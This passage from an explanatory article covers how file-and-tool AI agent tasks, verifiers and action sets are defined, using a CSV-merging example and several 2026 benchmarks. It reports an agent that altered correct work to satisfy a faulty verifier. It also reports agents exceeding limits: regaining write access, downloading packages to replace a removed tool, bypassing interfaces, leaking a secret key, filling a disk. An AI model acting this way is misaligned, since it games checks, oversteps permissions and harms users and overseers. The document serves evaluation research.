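# How tasks for AI agents that work on files and tools are defined and checked

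## A workspace task and its five parts

A file-and-tool agent is a program that lets a language model operate a computer. The model reads a user's request, calls a tool (to list a folder, open a document, run a script or send a message), reads the result, and chooses the next call. It repeats this until it considers the job finished. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw all work this way. An agent's workspace is the set of files, folders, application data and settings it can read or change.

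A workspace task differs from a question answered in text. A competition mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs, and a grader can compare the resulting line of text with the right answer. When an agent is asked to tidy up last quarter's accounts, most of the problem is in files that the request barely mentions. The agent has to open them to find out what they hold, and the result ends up in files as well. The steps also depend on one another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) explains that an agent modifies its environment as it works, so an early mistake can spread into later steps. In one of its examples, a flight-booking agent's last message may announce a booking, but the result that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database.

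Training or evaluating such an agent requires tasks with checkable results, and therefore an exact definition of what a task contains.

### The definition

A compact account comes from Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym*, a framework for building, training and testing OpenClaw agents. They define a task as five things:

τ = (p, s0, A, F, V)

- p, the instruction: the user's request in ordinary language.
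- s0, the initial state: the full content of the workspace before the agent acts.
- A, the action set: the tool calls and operations that the agent is able to make.
- F, the transition function: the rule that gives the next state from the present state and an action.
- V, the verifier: the procedure, specific to one task, that scores an attempt.

During an attempt the agent takes actions a_1, a_2 and so on up to a_H, where H is simply the number of actions. Each one turns the present state into the next:

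s_t = F(s_(t−1), a_t), for t = 1, …, H

The content of the workspace after the last action is the final state, sH. The agent may also send a reply, y, the closing message in which it tells the user what it did. The verifier then gives a score:

v = V(s0, sH, y), with v between 0 and 1

Full credit means v = 1. Bai and colleagues call the final state the task's primary output, ahead of the reply, because it contains the new and changed files.

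The verifier needs s0 as well as sH because what counts as a correct report depends on the files that were there at the start, and the final state alone doesn't show whether the agent damaged something along the way. The formula doesn't list the instruction p because V is specific to one task, but the individual checks inside V do take p as an input. The formula also deliberately omits the trajectory, which is the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations. Bai and colleagues argue that different agents can finish the same task through different valid sequences of actions, which makes it hard to judge the sequence consistently. They leave safety, efficiency and recovery from errors to later work.

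Answering a question in text is a limiting case of the definition. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, describes a question-answering system as one whose workspace is the supplied material, which it reads but does not change. Because the workspace does not change, sH equals s0, and the score can vary only with y.

### One task and one run

The following example, adapted from *ClawGym*, is small enough to follow in full. The instruction is: merge all CSV files in the project folder whose names contain "sales", add a column `source_file` that shows where each row came from, and save the result as `output/sales_report.csv`. (A CSV file is a plain-text table, with one row per line and commas between the values.)

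In the initial state the folder `project` holds three files. `sales_jan.csv` has 3 rows, `sales_feb.csv` has 2 and `costs.csv` has 4, leaving out the header line in each case. Beside it is an empty folder, `output`. Both sales files have the columns date, item and amount. The right result has 3 + 2 = 5 rows:

```
date,item,amount,source_file
2026-01-05,lamp,40,sales_jan.csv
2026-01-12,desk,180,sales_jan.csv
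2026-01-23,lamp,45,sales_jan.csv
2026-02-03,chair,75,sales_feb.csv
2026-02-17,desk,180,sales_feb.csv
```

An agent that merged every CSV file in the folder would produce 9 rows, and one that stopped after January would produce 3. The action set contains file operations (list, read, write, delete) and a command that runs a script. Here is one successful run.

| t | Action | What the agent observes | Workspace afterwards |
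|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | the instruction | s0: three CSV files, `output` empty |
| 1 | list `project` | three file names | same as s0 |
| 2 | read `sales_jan.csv` | a header and 3 rows | same as s0 |
| 3 | read `sales_feb.csv` | the same header and 2 rows | same as s0 |
| 4 | write a short script, `merge.py` | confirmation | s0 plus `merge.py` |
| 5 | run `merge.py` | "5 rows written" | s0 plus `merge.py` and `output/sales_report.csv` |
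| 6 | read `output/sales_report.csv` | a header and 5 rows | same as s5 |
| 7 | delete `merge.py` | confirmation | s0 plus `output/sales_report.csv` |

So H = 7. Only three of the seven actions changed the workspace, and the other four gave the agent information. The final state s7 differs from s0 by exactly one file. The agent then replies that it has merged two sales files into a five-row report. The verifier compares s0 with s7 and gives a score of 1.

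The agent need not wait for each result before making the next call. It could have requested both sales files together, in steps 2 and 3, before reading either one. Bai and colleagues therefore write the trajectory as alternating segments, each containing one or more actions or one or more observations. With those two calls made together, the run above would have seven actions in six action segments, and its states would be the same. Another agent might do the whole job with one long shell command. In that run H = 1 and the final state is again s0 plus the report, so V should give it the same score. If the first agent had stopped after step 6, the report would be just as good, but `merge.py` would still be there. Whether the leftover file lowers the score depends on what V checks.

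Actual runs are longer but similar in kind. The trajectories that Bai and colleagues kept for training contain on average 13 rounds of interaction and just under 16 tool calls. In one of their test tasks, the agent had to write two reports summarising three data files about software builds. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 listed the files, inspected their structure, ran a script over the records and wrote both reports, for a score of 1.000. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, first tried to read all the files with a wildcard that the tool could not expand. It got an error, found the files another way, read them and wrote both reports, for a score of 0.308. Both runs left two files with the right names in the right folder, so the difference in score came from what the files contained.

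### The vocabulary of checking

A verifier usually consists of several smaller tests. A code check is a program that tests one condition and returns true or false, for instance whether `output/sales_report.csv` exists. A rubric is a list of written criteria that a language model or a person scores, usually for qualities such as clarity or tone. A preservation check tests that something that should stay the same has not changed. In the example, it might confirm that `costs.csv` still holds its original four rows. A reference solution is a known correct completion. The state s7 would serve as one, and running V on it shows that full marks are possible.

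Agents and verifiers can both be wrong. False success is when the agent reports completion but the state shows the task is not done, for example when the reply describes a five-row report but the `output` folder is empty. False acceptance is when the verifier passes an attempt that does not meet the instruction. A verifier that checks only for a file with the right name would pass a blank one. False rejection is when the verifier fails an attempt that does meet the instruction. The instruction sets no row order, so a verifier that required January's rows to come first would fail correct reports that order the rows differently.

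The harness is the software that sets up the workspace, runs the agent and calls the verifier. Anthropic calls this the "evaluation harness" to distinguish it from the "agent harness", the software around the model that passes on its tool calls. But Xu and colleagues use "harness" alone to mean the agent's side. Anthropic also calls one attempt a "trial", the trajectory a "transcript" and the final state the "outcome". It calls each piece of scoring logic a "grader", and one task may have several.

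### Other notations

Several groups published similar definitions in 2026 with fewer or different symbols. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, defines a task as (x, e, c), where x is the instruction, e is a procedure that initialises the environment, and c is a set of criteria that a program can check. Running e produces the initial state. For the sales task, e would be a script that creates two folders and three files. The definition omits actions and transitions because the sandbox, an isolated copy of a desktop computer, supplies both.

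Leaving out the action set, A, allows the same task to serve agents with different action sets, since the criteria concern the final state. Wei and colleagues tried this on 343 tasks that suit both the mouse and the command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of them using screenshots and clicks, taking an average of 622 seconds per task. With commands and scripts, it completed 67.2%, averaging 141 seconds. The two settings also used different agent software, so the gap can't be attributed to the action set alone. Still, they don't seem to be the same test of the model, which is a reason to specify A.

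*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training agents that use computers, defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a verifier, written (I, E, V). E includes both the initial state and the transition function, much as a prepared virtual machine contains both the files and the software that will change them. The paper defines the action space separately, as a mix of mouse, keyboard and shell operations.

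*Work Agents* has the widest scheme, with six elements: task, model, harness, workspace, outcome and verification. Two of them, the model and the harness, describe the agent, so the task proper rests on the other four. "Task" (T) here covers more than an instruction, since it includes constraints, resources, permissions and the conditions for completion. The workspace is E, the outcome O, and the assessment at some moment t is V(T, E_0, τ_(0:t), E_t, O_t), where τ_(0:t) is the trajectory up to that moment. (The letter τ stood for the whole task in *ClawGym*.)

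| Source | Notation | Initial state | Actions and transitions | What the verifier has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | (p, s0, A, F, V) | explicit | explicit | s0, sH and the reply |
| Wei and colleagues | (x, e, c) | implicit: the product of running e | both implicit in the sandbox | the final state |
| Yu and colleagues | (I, E, V) | implicit in E | actions in a separate definition, transitions implicit in E | the outcome of the run |
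| Xu and colleagues | T, E, O and V, plus model and harness | explicit, as E_0 | both implicit in the harness and the workspace | task, E_0, trajectory, present state and outcome |

Most of these differences are superficial, and a reader can translate one scheme into another, but two are substantive. Xu and colleagues let the verifier use the trajectory, so it could penalise an agent that deleted `costs.csv` and then restored it, whereas V(s0, sH, y) could detect this only if the reply mentioned it. Xu and colleagues also allow events outside the agent's control to change the workspace, such as a colleague adding `sales_mar.csv` to the project folder halfway through the run. The equation s_t = F(s_(t−1), a_t) has no term for such events.

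### Where the form comes from

The skeleton is more than fifty years old. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a program at the Stanford Research Institute that planned the movements of a robot. A problem for STRIPS had three components: an initial world model, a set of operators, and a goal condition. The world model was a list of logical formulas, such as AT(B, b) for "box B is at location b". Each operator had a precondition, a list of formulas to delete and a list to add. To push an object k from m to n, the robot and the object both had to be at m; afterwards the program deleted those two facts and added that both were at n. The goal was a formula as well. "Get Boxes B and C to Location a" became

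AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a)

and the program had solved the problem once it reached a world model from which a theorem prover could derive that formula. The initial model corresponds to s0, the operators to A and F together, and the goal formula does the work of V.

By the 1990s researchers had extended the same planning methods from robots to files. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) presented a "software robot" at the University of Washington whose actions were UNIX commands for handling files, sending mail and fetching documents over the network. It too took a goal written in logic, searched a library of action descriptions and assembled a plan.

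Work on language-model agents often uses a different formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process, which models an agent that acts step by step in a system whose state it can see only in part. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, defines this process as (S, O, A, T, R): a set of states, a set of observations, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. T is the same as F in the five-part definition. R replaces the goal formula and gives a number, at most 1, at the last step. The instruction is part of what the agent observes. None of the five symbols stands for a particular starting state.

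*OSWorld* gives every task a setup configuration, which downloads files, opens applications and arranges windows, and an evaluation script, which collects evidence after the run and tests it. If the user wanted Amazon's cookies deleted from the browser, the script reads the browser's cookie data and checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. The benchmark has 369 tasks, with 302 distinct initial states and 134 evaluation functions. Nine computer science students built it, which took about one hour of work per setup and two per evaluation. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because they concern a feature that no longer exists, and the agent gets credit on these for declaring failure.

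The best model in the 2024 paper completed 12.24% of the tasks. The model of Yu and colleagues scores 80.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition that the *OSWorld* project page dates to July 2025. The form of the task has hardly changed since 2024. *MatToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on materials-science software, still uses the decision-process notation and gives each task a sequence of setup steps and an evaluator for the final state. Each task in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows across several platforms, also has an evaluator, which the harness runs on the final state once the agent has stopped.

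### The goal that nobody has written yet

These benchmarks use notation similar to that of STRIPS, but they specify goals differently. A classical planner receives its goal as a formal condition, and the same condition is the test of whether it has succeeded, so the goal and the test always match. In a workspace task, the two are separate. The agent receives p, a sentence in ordinary language, and the test is V, which someone else has written and which the agent normally does not see.

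Translating the sentence into the condition takes work, and in the planning literature a person had usually done it before the program started. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, the technical note that preceded the article, translate the task "push a box to place b" as (∃u)(BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some u is a box and is at b. Any box can meet this condition, which is a sensible interpretation of "a box" but would not satisfy a user who had a particular box in mind.

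Etzioni and Weld faced this problem directly because their users were ordinary people. Their example is a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). They ask which Mitchell and which memos the user means, and what should happen if the memos are confidential. They concluded that a request is "a clue or a hint" to what the person wants, not a full specification. Their software had users fill in a form instead of writing free text, then translated the form into logic. The resulting goal covers every memo about the budget that does not contain the word "draft", a condition that was missing from the original request and that the user had to add through the form.

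A formal goal can also leave out things the user cares about. Etzioni and Weld imagine asking for disk use below 90% and having a planner meet that goal exactly by deleting irreplaceable files.

For the sales task, the formal condition might be as follows. Let C be the set of CSV files in `project`, in s0, whose names contain "sales". Then the report in sH must contain, for each file f in C and each row r of f, one row consisting of r and the name of f, and no other rows. With the files above, C has two members and the count is five. The condition settles three points that the instruction leaves open: row order does not matter, files in subfolders of `project` do not count, and the new column holds a bare file name.

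In *OSWorld* the students made such decisions when they wrote the evaluation scripts, and in *ClawGym* a language model, GPT-5, made them when it generated the checks. The agent has to make the same decisions from the instruction alone. If it fills the column with `project/sales_jan.csv` where the author of the verifier expected `sales_jan.csv`, a strict check will fail the attempt, even though both readings of the instruction are reasonable.

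## The instruction and the starting workspace

Nearly every request leaves several small questions open, such as whether `source_file` should hold a bare name or a path. People who write instructions know their own folders, and they rarely describe what is already in front of them or what they assume anyone would do. The agent and whoever writes the verifier both have to fill these gaps from other evidence, much of which is in the starting workspace.

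### What the user leaves unsaid

In the sales task, the user states which files to take, what to do with their rows, which column to add and where to save the report. The agent has to open the files to learn that January and February use the same three columns in the same order, which means it can stack the rows as they are. If the February amounts were in cents, the agent would have to convert them for the report to be correct, even though the instruction doesn't include that step. A reasonable user also expects, without saying so, that the report will have a single header line, the source files will keep their contents, and `costs.csv` will still be there afterwards.

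Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe this gap formally. A task has true requirements r_1, …, r_n, each a test that a state x either meets (1) or fails (0), and the outcome is their product:

U(x) = r_1(x) · r_2(x) · … · r_n(x)

A single unmet requirement makes the outcome 0. The instruction expresses only the user's understanding of the requirements, which may be incomplete or mistaken. The running example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. But the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

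Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' exchanges with coding agents, to see how common such gaps are. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. The agent could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, but the rest had to come from the user.

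They then built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each, all discoverable from the code, the records or test runs. GPT-5.6-Sol met all five requirements in 64.1% of the tasks when it had the full specification and in 10.9% when it had a partial instruction. Kimi-K3's rate fell from 75.0% to 21.9%. Ordinary requests would probably lower these rates less, because the partial instructions omit so much: 39% cover none of the five requirements, and none covers more than two. The audit of failures helps explain the drop, since the agent mishandled evidence about the requirements in 72 of 100 failed attempts. Some agents replaced a rule documented in the project with one of their own, and others never fixed a violation printed by a test they had run.

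*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests models on expectations that people do not think to state. A user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" still expects the agent to keep active projects and files without backups, much as Etzioni and Weld's user did not want irreplaceable files deleted to reach a disk quota. People can disagree about what is obvious, so two experts had to confirm that each expectation was shared and not peculiar to the scenario's author. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios in early 2026. That rate applies to hard cases, because a scenario was kept only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed.

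In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 48 tasks in a full version and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in four agent programs and applied the same checks to all seven versions. One task is a sales report, and its reduced versions no longer identify the authoritative data source.

| Version | Finished the work | Kept the constraints | Both |
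|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An unclear goal or context mostly keeps the agent from finishing. When the constraints are missing, agents finish as often as before but break the constraints nearly every time. The 0.0% partly follows from the design, because the checks enforce a rule that nobody told the agent. Whether such a test is fair depends on whether the agent could have discovered the rule. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, calls an unstated intent "recoverable" if the agent can infer it from earlier sessions or workspace files, or learn it by asking. An agent can meet an unrecoverable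 requirement only by luck.

### Five rows or eleven

Suppose the instruction is unchanged, but the `project` folder also has a subfolder, `archive`, which holds `sales_2024.csv` with 6 rows in the same three columns. The report has 3 + 2 = 5 rows if "in the project folder" means directly inside it, or 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 rows if the phrase includes subfolders.

The user wrote "all", and the archived file is inside the project folder, which favours including it. But people usually archive files to get them out of the way, and including this one would produce an odd report that covers 2024 and early 2026 but nothing in between. An agent may choose between these readings without noticing, because the shell pattern `project/*sales*.csv` matches two files, while the command `find project -name "*sales*.csv"` returns three, and either is a natural first thing to type.

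The simplest remedy is to rewrite the instruction, for example by adding "ignore subfolders". *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates training tasks for computer-using agents, does this on a large scale. Language models from several families vote on whether to keep each task, change its instruction or reject it. If most vote for a change, the system uses the revision from the most confident of those voters. Rewriting makes scoring cleaner but makes the task less like a real request. The loss of realism hardly matters when testing whether an agent can merge tables, but telling the agent to ignore subfolders rules out testing whether it notices the archive.

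Alternatively, the verifier can accept both results. It must then accept two complete reports, one with the 5 correct rows and one with the 11, because a rule that accepted any count from 5 to 11 would also pass a half-merged archive. If `source_file` can hold either a bare name or a path, there are four valid reports, and more if row order can vary. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers for agents that use web services. For 42 of the 48 tasks in its main study, the researchers prepared two different valid results, and a verifier had to accept both. They also excluded three tasks from another part of the benchmark because the instructions left a boundary undeclared. In one, the unclear boundary was between an event's title and a phrase about its attendees.

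A third possibility is for the agent to ask. This requires an action for asking questions and someone to answer them. Liu and colleagues provide a tool called `ask_user` and a language model that plays the user. Without an answer, an agent that stops to ask about the archive leaves sH equal to s0 and gets the same score as an agent that does nothing.

Agents seldom ask for clarification. In Huang and colleagues' underspecified runs, three of the four agent programs asked 8.5% to 10.7% of the time, and the fourth, NullClaw, asked 26.6% of the time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing arguments for a tool call. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of question answering, found that models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but don't reveal the doubt when they simply answer. Recognising ambiguity therefore doesn't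 seem to be the main obstacle. The models were even less likely to ask when they had retrieved documents to work from, and an agent with a folder of files may be in a similar position.

Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers would have helped. For every run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and program on the full version of the task. This raises the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing. The second increase implies that agents asked questions in about 4% of the runs with missing constraints, assuming the usual success rate on the full tasks. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists. The estimates are optimistic because they assume that an answer restores everything missing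 from the task.

Questions take up the user's time as well. An agent that asked about row order, header lines and text encoding before merging five rows would be a nuisance. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises excessive questions as well as missed ones. For the archive, the agent can save the user time by picking the likelier reading and reporting that it merged two files and left out `archive`, so that the user can object. A verifier can give credit for this report only if it checks the agent's reply.

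The workspace can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose `project` contained a `README.txt` with the line "archive: closed years, keep out of reports". The instruction would still be incomplete, but the right answer would be 5 rows, and an agent that produced 11 would have overlooked something it could have read. This task would test judgement better than the ambiguous one.

### What the agent sees of the starting state

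The agent receives observations, never the whole initial state, s0. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second function, alongside the transition function, that gives the observation an action reveals in a given state. For example, listing `project` reveals the names of its files and of the subfolder `archive`, but not that the subfolder holds a sales file or how many rows any file has.

Different states can produce the same observation. For example, an agent that lists only `project/*.csv` sees the same three files whether or not the archive exists. The verifier isn't limited to the agent's observations. In the tasks of Wei and colleagues, the agent works from screenshots, while the verifier reads saved files and application databases. In one task, the agent must create nested collections in Zotero, a reference manager. The starting state is a database file, `zotero.sqlite`, but the agent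 sees only the program's window.

When an agent misses a requirement, either s0 lacked the information or the agent did not look for it. If s0 lacked it, the task is defective. Liu and colleagues had human reviewers confirm that the workspace contained evidence for every requirement and that the evidence pointed to a single required behaviour. The reviewers also repaired tasks in which a file stated a requirement outright, so they would not have accepted a README as plain as the one about the archive.

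### Building the starting state

Bai and colleagues work backwards from the instruction. They first identify the files that the request presupposes and list them as triples of path, type and content specification. GPT-5 then writes each file and puts it in place. For the sales task with the archive, the list would be:

```
(project/sales_jan.csv, CSV, date, item, amount; 3 rows, January 2026)
(project/sales_feb.csv, CSV, same columns; 2 rows, February 2026)
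(project/costs.csv, CSV, 4 rows of costs)
(project/archive/sales_2024.csv, CSV, same columns; 6 rows, 2024)
```

Explicit columns and values let a checker recompute the expected result. But the list describes only the files in s0. It has no obvious entry for the empty folder `output`, let alone for an open application or a logged-in account.

The initialisation procedure of Wei and colleagues, e, can also prepare user profiles and application settings. They write s0 ~ e, the notation for drawing a sample, which allows two runs of e to produce slightly different machines. Tasks need only 1.3 files on average. A task about sales commissions starts from one workbook with 20 records, and a task about building a recipe collection starts from no files.

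Wang and colleagues produce the starting state together with a goal state, which serves as a reference solution. One agent, the Generator, writes two scripts, `initial_setup.py` and `golden_patch.py`, and runs them on two virtual machines. One machine then holds the workspace before the task and the other holds the finished work. A second agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward program that will act as the verifier. It can inspect both machines but not the scripts, because an agent that knew how the goal state came about would tend to re-check that procedure and not the task. The two agents have up to five rounds to satisfy five conditions:

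1. The setup script runs without error.
2. The script for the goal state runs without error.
3. The reward on the goal state is 1.
4. The reward on the starting state is 0.
5. The reward program contains no forbidden shortcut, such as giving points merely because a file exists.

For the sales task, the first machine would hold the CSV files and an empty `output` folder, and the second would also hold the report. The conditions expose a reward program that rejects the correct report or gives credit for the untouched folder, but they do not reliably expose the archive problem. If both agents assume that the archive should be excluded, all five conditions hold, and the reward program will fail every agent that includes it. The loop reveals the ambiguity only if the two agents read the instruction differently, which is less likely because the Discriminator sees the finished report. Still, Wang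 and colleagues found that ambiguous instructions and unsolvable specifications account for most of the tasks that fail after five rounds.

If the starting workspace must get a reward of exactly 0, a preservation check, such as one that `costs.csv` is unchanged, can't earn points of its own, because it passes before the agent has done anything. It has to act as a deduction or as a condition for other points. Bai and colleagues apply a looser version of this test by running the code checks on the initial files and discarding any checker that already awards a non-trivial score.

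### Resets, snapshots and missing parts

Every attempt at a task should begin from the same s0. If the harness ran the sales task twice in one workspace, the second agent would find a finished `output/sales_report.csv` and could score 1 by doing nothing. The harness can run the setup procedure again in a fresh sandbox, as Wei and colleagues do, or restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the state. A snapshot restores the same data every time, but it is larger and harder to inspect than a setup script. A script may build a slightly different machine each time if it downloads a file or uses today's date.

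The verifier also needs a record of s0, because the agent may overwrite parts of it during the run. Ning and colleagues' verifiers query the states before and after the run through separate connections. To save space, the benchmark stores a few full snapshots and, for every other state, the database rows that differ.

Wang and colleagues built 94 mock web applications so that the harness can read, insert or reset a session's whole state through one interface. The same mail program can therefore start with an empty inbox, unanswered messages before a deadline, or a large backlog. Each attempt has its own session, so many agents can use one application at the same time without seeing each other's changes.

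Copies of files and application data often omit other things that affect the result, such as the current date. "Last month's sales" means January in a February run and February in a March run, so the harness must either fix the date or let the verifier work it out. Copying files can also reset their modification times, so the agent can't use those times to find the latest version. For desktop programs, the setup must leave the application open on the screen. Wang and colleagues warn that graphical programs fail silently when a script starts them without a display.

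The network is harder to copy. Wang and colleagues rejected live websites because logins, rate limits and changing content prevent the harness from inserting, inspecting or restoring the sites' state. The mock versions they used instead have no logins, network delays, rate limits or rare server failures, so an agent never has to deal with these.

Tasks also usually lack background activity, such as a synchronisation program that adds files during the run. OpenClaw inserts timed messages into long sessions, and Bai and colleagues removed these from their training records because the messages did not help to solve the task. *π-Bench* instead treats such signals as part of the work. A session can begin with one, and the agent should recognise it and respond.

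### Mock files and real ones

Bai and colleagues prefer generated files because such files make a task self-contained and repeatable, are consistent with the verifier, and expose nobody's private data. Privacy alone may be enough reason to use them, since a real sales folder is likely to contain customers' names.

Generated folders are probably too tidy, though. A real one might contain `sales_feb (1).csv`, a file with semicolons between the values, or a file with a row of totals that a careless merge would count as a sale. A model that generates files to fit an instruction is unlikely to add any of these. In *ClawGym*, GPT-5 writes the instruction, the files and the checks, so one mistaken assumption can affect all three. People who rated 50 of these tasks gave file consistency 4.36 out of 5 and task feasibility 3.50, the lowest of their four scores. None of the scores measures how closely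 the files resemble a real user's.

Wei and colleagues use generated files in real applications, so the tasks include the actual quirks of programs such as LibreOffice or Blender. But they reject proposed tasks whose input files would be hard to generate coherently, which favours tasks that start from simple files.

Training in mock environments carries over to some extent. After training on the tasks of Wang and colleagues, the larger of two models improved from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified and from 54.0% to 56.0% on WebArena, a browser benchmark whose sites did not appear in the training. But WebArena's sites are also clones, so these results don't show how well a score on mock files predicts success in a folder someone has used for years. Generated files are the practical choice for training and repeatable comparisons, but a claim about work in people's own folders needs at least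 some tests on real folders.

### One instruction, several right results

The sales instruction doesn't specify how many rows the report should have. If someone adds two rows to `sales_feb.csv` before the run, the correct report in the original example has seven rows instead of five, even though the instruction is the same. A verifier that recomputes the expected rows from s0 still works, but one with the number 5 hard-coded now rejects correct reports.

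Ning and colleagues measured how often generated verifiers make this kind of mistake. Their main study has 48 task families on copies of four web services: Linear for tracking issues, Slack for messages, Box for files, and a calendar. Each family has one instruction and three starting states. A model writes the verifier for the original state. The second state differs from the original only in data irrelevant to the task, and the third differs in a way that changes what the instruction requires.

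In one family, a user who manages garden plots in Linear asks the agent, among other things, to assign plot B3 to Rashida and "keep its initial status". In the original start the status is Active, and in the changed start it is Dormant. The correct condition is therefore a comparison:

status_after(B3) = status_before(B3)

| Status before | Status after | Correct result? | Verifier that requires "Active" | Verifier that compares |
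|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | yes | passes it | passes it |
| Dormant | Dormant | yes | fails it | passes it |
| Dormant | Active | no | passes it | fails it |

The model DeepSeek Pro wrote two verifiers for this family, one of which contained the constant "Active". That verifier was right on the original starting workspace, but on the changed one it rejected a correct result and accepted a wrong one. The other verifier compared the two states and made neither error.

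Two models, DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek Pro, each wrote two verifiers per family, or 96 per model. The prompt included an instruction to derive anything data-dependent from the state before the run. On the changed start, 82 of Flash's 96 verifiers and 79 of Pro's gave the correct verdict on every test. The tests included valid results, faulty results and a replay of a decision that was right on the original start but wrong on the changed one.

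These counts mix verifiers that the change broke with verifiers that were wrong from the beginning. Of the 89 Flash verifiers that passed every test on the original start, 82 also passed every test on the changed one, so the change broke about 8% of them. For Pro, 78 of 83 still passed, so the change broke about 6%, and one verifier that had failed at first became correct. Changes to unrelated data broke none. When the models wrote new verifiers for the changed start, 82 of Flash's 96 were fully correct, the same number as with the reused verifiers, and 86 of Pro's 96 were. For both models, the difference in average accuracy between reused and rewritten verifiers was small enough to be due to chance. Both models ran with reasoning mode off, and each family has only one relevant change, so the rates may not hold for other models or larger changes.

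Some errors were harder to spot than a remembered status. In one Linear family, the name Elena refers to a different person in the changed start, but both Flash verifiers still looked for the old Elena's identifier. In a Box family, the user wants every JSON file that meets a condition, and the relevant record can be either at the top level or inside a list called `results`. One verifier did not look inside the list. It judged all twelve ordinary results correctly, but it found only eight of the nine qualifying files and so accepted a replay that omitted a newly required one.

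An outdated verifier can also lead an agent to spoil work that was already correct. In a second experiment, Ning and colleagues used a verifier to decide whether to deliver an agent's work or send the agent back to continue. They ran 44 cases, each from two saved points in a run. The harness delivered correct work from both points in 32 of the 33 cases where the verifier made no errors on the changed start, but in only 1 of the 11 where the verifier made errors. In one failure, the agent had correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the verifier rejected the result because it still checked for the old team. The agent was told only that its work had not passed the check. It then moved two issues to the old team, and the verifier passed them.

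## The action set and how actions change the workspace

An action is an operation that the harness can execute. Yu and colleagues give each action a type and a dictionary of arguments. For example, `computer.click` takes a pair of coordinates, and `shell.exec` takes a command. If a model writes "I will now delete merge.py" but calls no tool, it hasn't acted, and the workspace doesn't change. Two agents with the same instruction and folder can face very different amounts of work if their action sets differ.

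### What an agent can do and what it should do

Suppose an agent finishes the sales report and then tries to tidy up by deleting `costs.csv`. It can attempt this if its interface includes a delete tool or a shell where it can run `rm`. Permissions determine whether the deletion takes effect. The interface and permissions may both allow the deletion even though the user, who asked for a merged report, would not approve of losing the cost records.

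Permissions limit the action set. A forbidden operation can either be missing from A or remain in A with F(s, a) = s, in which case the agent gets an error message and nothing changes. The second version is more convenient because some agents can change their own permissions during a run. On Linux, marking `costs.csv` as read-only does not prevent its deletion, which depends on the permissions of its folder, `project`. To prevent deletion, the harness has to make `project` read-only and give it to another account, since an agent that owns the folder can restore its own write access with one command.

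Removing a tool doesn't always remove the ability it gave the agent. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the tasks in *OSWorld*, found that some agents downloaded Python packages to edit spreadsheets even though they had no code-execution tool. An agent that controls a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands.

Some researchers limit an agent's actions only in the prompt, so the limit works only if the agent obeys it. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told their command-line agents to change files only through a library of ready-made commands, although the agents also had a shell.

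Many unwanted actions are both possible and permitted. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer workflows, describes an agent that published a software project with a secret key still in one of its files. Another agent noticed about 398 MB of free disk space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. In 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks, for example by reading a web application's internal data through the browser. Not every user would mind a bypass, and some of these steps leave no trace in the final state. OpenAI tests its models for unwanted actions such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly. GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this figure is relative and doesn't give Astra's actual rate.

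### One command or two dozen clicks

The sales task shows how much the interface affects the number of actions.

| Interface | How the agent could merge the files | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | list the folder, read both sales files, write the report | 4 |
| Shell | run one command | 1 |
| Application interface | have a spreadsheet program open both files, append the February rows, fill the new column and save | about 5 |
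| Mouse and keyboard | do the same through windows, cells and dialogs | about 23 |

With file tools alone, the model has to write out all the rows itself. That is easy with five rows, but slow and error-prone with five thousand. A shell command leaves the copying to a program:

```
cd project && awk 'NR==1 {print $0 ",source_file"} FNR>1 {print $0 "," FILENAME}' *sales*.csv > ../output/sales_report.csv
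```

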